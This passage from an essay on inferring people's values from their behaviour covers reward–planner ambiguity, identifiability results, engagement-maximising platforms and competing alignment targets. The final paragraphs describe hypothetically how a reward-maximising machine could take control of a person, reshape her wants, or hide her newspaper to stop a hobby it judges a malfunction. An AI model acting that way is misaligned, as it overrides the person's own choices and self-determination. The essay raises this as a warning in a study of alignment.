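Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result about this kind of ambiguity. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns what she wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. Even if he could predict everything she would ever do, any reward function would fit if combined with a suitable planner. Whatever a machine then did on her behalf, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

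Scientists often choose between theories that fit the evidence equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not help here, because some absurd explanations are very simple:

- The baker wants nothing, and her planner produces the same behaviour whatever she wants.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and she is perfectly rational.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does at each moment, and she is perfectly irrational.

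They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory. Someone who already has a program for the baker's behaviour needs only a few more lines to state any of these three. A sensible account needs much more detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine. For any sensible account, there is another, nearly as simple, in which all her wants are reversed and she always acts against them.

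The article proves that the absurd explanations are simple, but it only conjectures, with informal arguments, that every sensible account is more complicated. The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible account was a single symbol. Still, anyone who thinks that behaviour and simplicity are enough now has to show why. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They compare this with Hume's point that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is".

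One such assumption concerns where the baker's caring weights belong. We could include them in her reward function, which would then represent pull, and say that she acts just as she wants to. Or we could put them in her planner and let the reward function represent value, which would make her devotion to crosswords a defect in how she pursues what is good. Frankfurt would choose the first description, and a strict believer in proportionality would be drawn to the second. Both predict that she spends her evenings the same way, so the dispute over whether caring should be proportional to value becomes a choice about how to build the model.

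Armstrong and Mindermann also describe Alice, who is playing poker with Bob and decides to call with a strong hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may love him, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that his cards are better. These aims are opposites, but either would explain the call. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether she was estimating the cards or Bob's mood. If she were human, we would watch what she did when she knew Bob's hand, but interpreting it would rely on ordinary assumptions about how people pursue money and love.

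In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose a different assumption, "resource rationality". On this view, many apparent mistakes are sensible uses of limited time, memory and attention. Habits, for example, save people from planning everything afresh. An observer who assumed this would rely more on decisions that people had thought about for longer, and would have a reason to reject the theory that people always act against their wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered this approach and thought it extremely difficult to carry out. Even if it succeeds, it explains how people fall short of their aims. The baker may not be falling short of hers, so the approach would not tell us where to put her weights.

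### What later research has added

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observed that the standard models of human behaviour were wrong in most applications, and that little research had examined how much this mattered. Since then, researchers have described more exactly what one can and can't infer about people's values from their behaviour, mostly in simple mathematical settings.

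*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour determines a reward function only up to a "potential", a quantity that depends on the situation a person is in. Roughly, if we add a reward for reaching a situation and subtract it when she leaves, her best course of action stays the same. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives an extreme case, in which the reward for each action is just the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. The reward for an action then includes all its later benefits. The behaviour of a man who goes to the dentist to keep his teeth would therefore fit a reward function on which he likes the drilling for its own sake.

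Researchers usually deal with this by adopting a convention, such as setting the reward for one particular action to zero. This picks out one of the reward functions that fit, but does not show that it is the true one. A better way to find out why the man goes to the dentist is to change the circumstances. If a pill made drilling unnecessary, he would presumably stop going. Similarly, if Ruth's brother kept playing after the prizes stopped, he would show that he does not play only for money. Changing the circumstances can therefore help separate what people want as an end from what they want as a means. It does not separate value from caring weight, because only their product affects the choice in every circumstance.

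In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi, Stuart Russell and colleagues (2026) study people who are still finding out what they like. Their example is someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that she likes thrillers best. If we assume only that her choices become, on average, as good as always making the best single choice, we can learn which kind of film is best for her, but no method can guarantee a good estimate of how much better it is. We can estimate the sizes of the rewards if she keeps choosing somewhat randomly, in line with the formula above, and if we know β and the sum of all the rewards. In the baker's case, the stranger can infer that the difference in pull is about 1 because she occasionally spends an evening at the choir. If she never went, he would know only that the difference was large.

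Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, examine people who misperceive how things turn out. For example, a diner with a rosy memory might remember 90 per cent of her good meals as good, and half of her bad ones as good too. If she eats at two cafés where 60 and 20 per cent of the meals are good, she will remember 0.9 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 74 per cent of meals at the first as good, and 0.9 × 20 + 0.5 × 80 = 58 per cent at the second. A second diner has an accurate memory, but 74 and 58 per cent of the meals at her two cafés really are good. If both diners learn from experience in the same way, their choices will always have the same probabilities. An observer who sees only where they eat, and not how good the meals are, therefore can't tell which diner he is watching.

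Intervening can help detect a bias that depends on what the person already believes. Suppose a diner is so confident in her favourite café that she dismisses bad meals there as flukes. If the observer arranges a long enough run of bad meals, an accurate diner will go elsewhere, while the biased one will keep coming back. The test fails for some fixed biases. For example, a diner who overlooks some good meals but never mistakes a bad meal for a good one reacts to the run exactly as an accurate diner does. Nobody has yet proved whether observation alone could detect the confident diner's bias. The test also requires deliberately giving someone bad meals to learn about her, which she may reasonably resent.

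*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) states that if two possible people would leave exactly the same records but ought to be treated differently, any method that relies on the records alone must fail at least half the time for one of them. This is because the method's chances of giving each answer are the same for both people, and the two chances cannot add up to more than one. More records of the same kind do not help, but reliable statements from the person, interventions, or good reasons to rule out one of the possibilities can.

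### Frequency is not importance

A simpler mistake is to judge worthwhile but unimportant pursuits by how often people choose them. Suppose a man eats ice cream every day and visits a particular friend twice a year. If the friend called in distress, he would leave his ice cream and go, and he wouldn't feel that he had made a sacrifice. Someone who only counted his choices would wrongly conclude that ice cream is the greater good, or at least that he cares about it more.

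The count mostly reflects which choices came up. On an ordinary day, he chooses between ice cream and no ice cream. If the cone has a pull of 3 and going without has a pull of 0, he will buy one on about 95 per cent of days, however little he cares about it. The record would show what his friend means to him only if he had to choose between his friend and ice cream, which may never happen.

Even when two concerns conflict, choices measure the difference in their strength worst where it is largest, because the agent then almost always chooses the stronger one. If going to his friend exceeds the cone in pull by 5, he will choose the cone about once in 150 conflicts; if it exceeds the cone by 10, he will do so about once in 22,000. We could hardly tell which is right from even twenty conflicts.

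### Chips and salad

Counting is especially misleading when a company designs what it offers to increase the count. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start with a guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips at a party. The host might refill the bowl, thinking the guest loves chips, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right. The researchers ask what happens when the people running an online platform, like a well-meaning host, want only to make its users happy.

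Their model divides a user into two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. The thoughtful self decides whether to visit in the first place, and controls whether to leave whenever the impulsive self is not hooked. Four numbers matter:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the thoughtful self.
- *W* is the value of what she would otherwise do with the time.
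- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the thoughtful self still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self.

A visit has two phases. In the first, the thoughtful self is still interested. This lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each is worth *v* − *W* after subtracting the cost of her time. In the second, she has had enough, but the impulsive self keeps going for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each of these costs her *W*. So, as long as she visits at all,

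expected length of visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the benefit would be negative, she stays away. Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8. She is then interested for five items on average and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content harder to put down.

| Probability that an item hooks her (*p*) | Items viewed per visit | Benefit per visit |
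|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| More than 5/6 | 0 (she stops visiting) | 0 |

A platform that measured happiness by the length of visits would raise *p* to 5/6, at which point the user gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when the platform can change only *p*. If it raised *p* a little more, its most engaged user would suddenly leave for good. If it instead left *p* at 0 and improved its content so that *q* rose to 0.9, she would again view ten items per visit, but her benefit would be 10. The platform can't distinguish these two cases by the length of her visits alone.

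The model is theoretical, but the Twitter audit found a similar conflict over political tweets. The model also suggests that whether a user keeps returning is a better sign of value than how much time she spends. In the model, her thoughtful self decides whether to visit, so her return shows that she expects some benefit, but not how much.

Like the economists' model of phone use, this model favors one self over the other, treating the thoughtful self's preferences as the person's actual preferences. That is reasonable when the choice is whether to eat chips at a party, but less reasonable for someone who plans every hour and stays late with friends only on impulse.

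### Other evidence, and how it misleads

Sacrifices seem more revealing than everyday choices, because people rarely give up a great deal for something that means little to them. A violinist who sells her instrument to pay for her son's operation shows that she cares about her son. But she may still care about the violin, and an observer who never learns about the operation may think she has lost interest in music. Pressure is just as easy to miss. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that putting one's career before one's relationships looks the same whether the cause is ambition or the expectations of others. People also make sacrifices because they think they ought to, even for things they don't care about, as Sen's example of the boys shows.

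Self-imposed limits, like those in the phone-use experiment, show that two of a person's desires conflict, but not which one to trust. For example, a man may limit his novel-reading because his father taught him that novels were a waste of time.

Another approach is to ask what a person would want after careful thought and with all the facts, which philosophers and economists call "laundered" preferences. Edelman and colleagues object that somebody has to decide what counts as having all the facts and which conditions distort a choice, and that nobody can decide this from the preferences themselves. Reflection is also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which people gave their opinion on a puzzle about rational choice, and some reversed it after hearing arguments for the other side. The order of the questions can also change what people say about their own values. Careful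 thought may also improve a person's judgement without changing what they care about.

A person's stated reasons can explain a choice that observation alone cannot. If the first boy says he took the small apple to be polite, the observer will not conclude that he prefers small apples. But people also invent flattering reasons and repeat slogans. When organisers ask the public about its values, some people reply with phrases such as "Family Values", which may express a considered position or just loyalty to a side. Edelman and colleagues add that when people discuss their values with a chatbot, it is hard to separate what they think from suggestions they merely accepted.

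These kinds of evidence fail in different ways, so they are more useful together. The stranger could ask the baker which she thinks is better, singing or crosswords. If she says singing, he can rule out the second and third rows of the table. He could then ask whether she would mind losing interest in the choir. If the thought troubles her, as the thought of losing interest in chess troubled Ruth's brother, the last row is unlikely too. He has to assume, as people often do about one another, that she is sincere and knows her own mind.

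### What should a system try to learn?

The stranger was only curious, but an AI system that planned the baker's evenings would have to act on some view of what it should serve, and researchers disagree about what that is.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argues that machines should aim to satisfy human preferences, be uncertain about what these are, and learn about them chiefly from human behaviour. He uses "preferences" broadly, to cover everything a person might care about. Uncertainty is an important safeguard because it gives a machine a reason to ask before it acts. On his view, the planner would probably leave the baker to her crosswords, which she would probably welcome.

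Developers often use a cruder method to train language models. They ask people to compare pairs of answers, then fit a reward function to the comparisons. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises this as revealed preference theory under another name, which substitutes preferences for values. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), such methods treat all feedback alike, whether it expresses a deep moral commitment or a passing taste. For example, they give an objection to cruelty the same weight as an objection to exclamation marks.

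Preferences also change. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) gives the example of someone who listens to rock for a time and later to electronic music, which violates the standard assumption that preferences stay the same. The article suggests that people construct their preferences from memory, identity and the company they keep, rather than starting with them. If so, a system that keeps someone company all day will help form the preferences it is supposed to learn.

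Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant. They argue that a system should follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects can agree on. They also reinterpret the data that developers collect. As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarises their point, a person who compares two answers is judging which is better *as an answer of that kind*. Someone who picks the clearer of two explanations of inheritance tax has not expressed a desire to read about the subject. An assistant that followed the standards of its role would keep the baker's diary accurately and not try to change what she cares about. But part of an assistant's role is to find out what people want, so the problem of inference remains, though within limits.

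They also suggest a model of choice that fits the baker better than a single reward function does. A person first evaluates her options by several standards, then weighs these evaluations against one another if she can, and then decides. She can therefore judge singing better by one standard and still decide against it. The model also allows for cases in which she cannot say which of two goods is better. An ordinary reward function adds up the rewards of separate moments. Unless each moment carries a record of the relevant past, it can't easily represent concerns that extend over time, such as keeping a promise or caring in Frankfurt's sense.

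Edelman and colleagues want systems to use "thick models of value", which distinguish values from tastes, addictions and fads, and record how values are connected. One method they describe defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental", so being honest with one's friends might qualify but getting rich would not. The method uses interviews to find out what people would pay attention to in a difficult case, such as advising a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Someone who begins with a slogan may find that she really looks for kindness or support.

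This comes closer than the other proposals to asking what people value for its own sake. But a list of such criteria identifies a kind of value without measuring its amount, and someone can sincerely name a criterion that has little influence on her life. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

Finally, a system might aim at what is good regardless of what anyone cares about. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper, defends a limited version of this. It argues that people's preferences, even coherent ones, often lead societies into dysfunction, so developers should aim at competence within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt to people's differences only within these limits. Someone could accept this without thinking that a machine should promote the best goods in general. A system that did promote them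 might keep booking the baker into choir practice, if its designers believed in proportionality. It would also need a theory of which goods are best, which no record of behaviour could supply.

### When a gap is the agent's own business

Whether a gap between what someone judges valuable and what she does should be corrected depends partly on its cause. The diner with the rosy memory is wrong about a fact. If she wants good food, telling her how often each café serves a bad meal helps her get it, and she can ignore the advice if she prefers a café for its waiters. A person who has set a limit on her phone use has asked for help resisting temptation, so enforcing the limit serves one of her own wishes. The system should still let her lift the limit on an evening when a friend needs her.

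The baker, by contrast, has no false beliefs about singing or crosswords, she hasn't asked anyone to reform her, and nobody suffers when she stays at home. Hurka may think that her concern is out of proportion, but he does not claim that she does anything wrong, and philosophers who accept blameless indifference see no fault in her. A supporter of proportionality might argue with her, but that does not give an assistant permission to manage her.

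The man who left an injured cyclist in the road can't say that his indifference is nobody else's business, because it affects her too. Still, it would be a mistake to describe him as really wanting to help her and failing to act on it. A system that attributed good wishes to everybody would misrepresent people like him, and the cyclist's claim on him doesn't depend on what he wants. A designer has better reason to forbid the system to help him harm others than to make it treat him as if he would never want to.

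Stocker's man who no longer helps strangers is harder to classify. If he is exhausted and misses his old concern, he might welcome help in recovering it. If he has accepted a life with narrower concerns, the strangers may still have a claim on him, but he is no longer failing by his own standards. He behaves the same way in both cases, so someone would have to ask him which one applies.

Armstrong and Mindermann show why the distinction matters more for a powerful system than for a stranger at a window. In their framework, a machine that tries to maximise a person's supposed reward can gain by taking control whenever she acts irrationally, or by changing her so that she wants something easier to provide. They note that the framework does not yet include a notion of self-determination that would count against this. If a system put the baker's caring weights in the planner, it would class her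 love of crosswords as a malfunction and have a reason to keep her from doing them, for example by hiding the newspaper.
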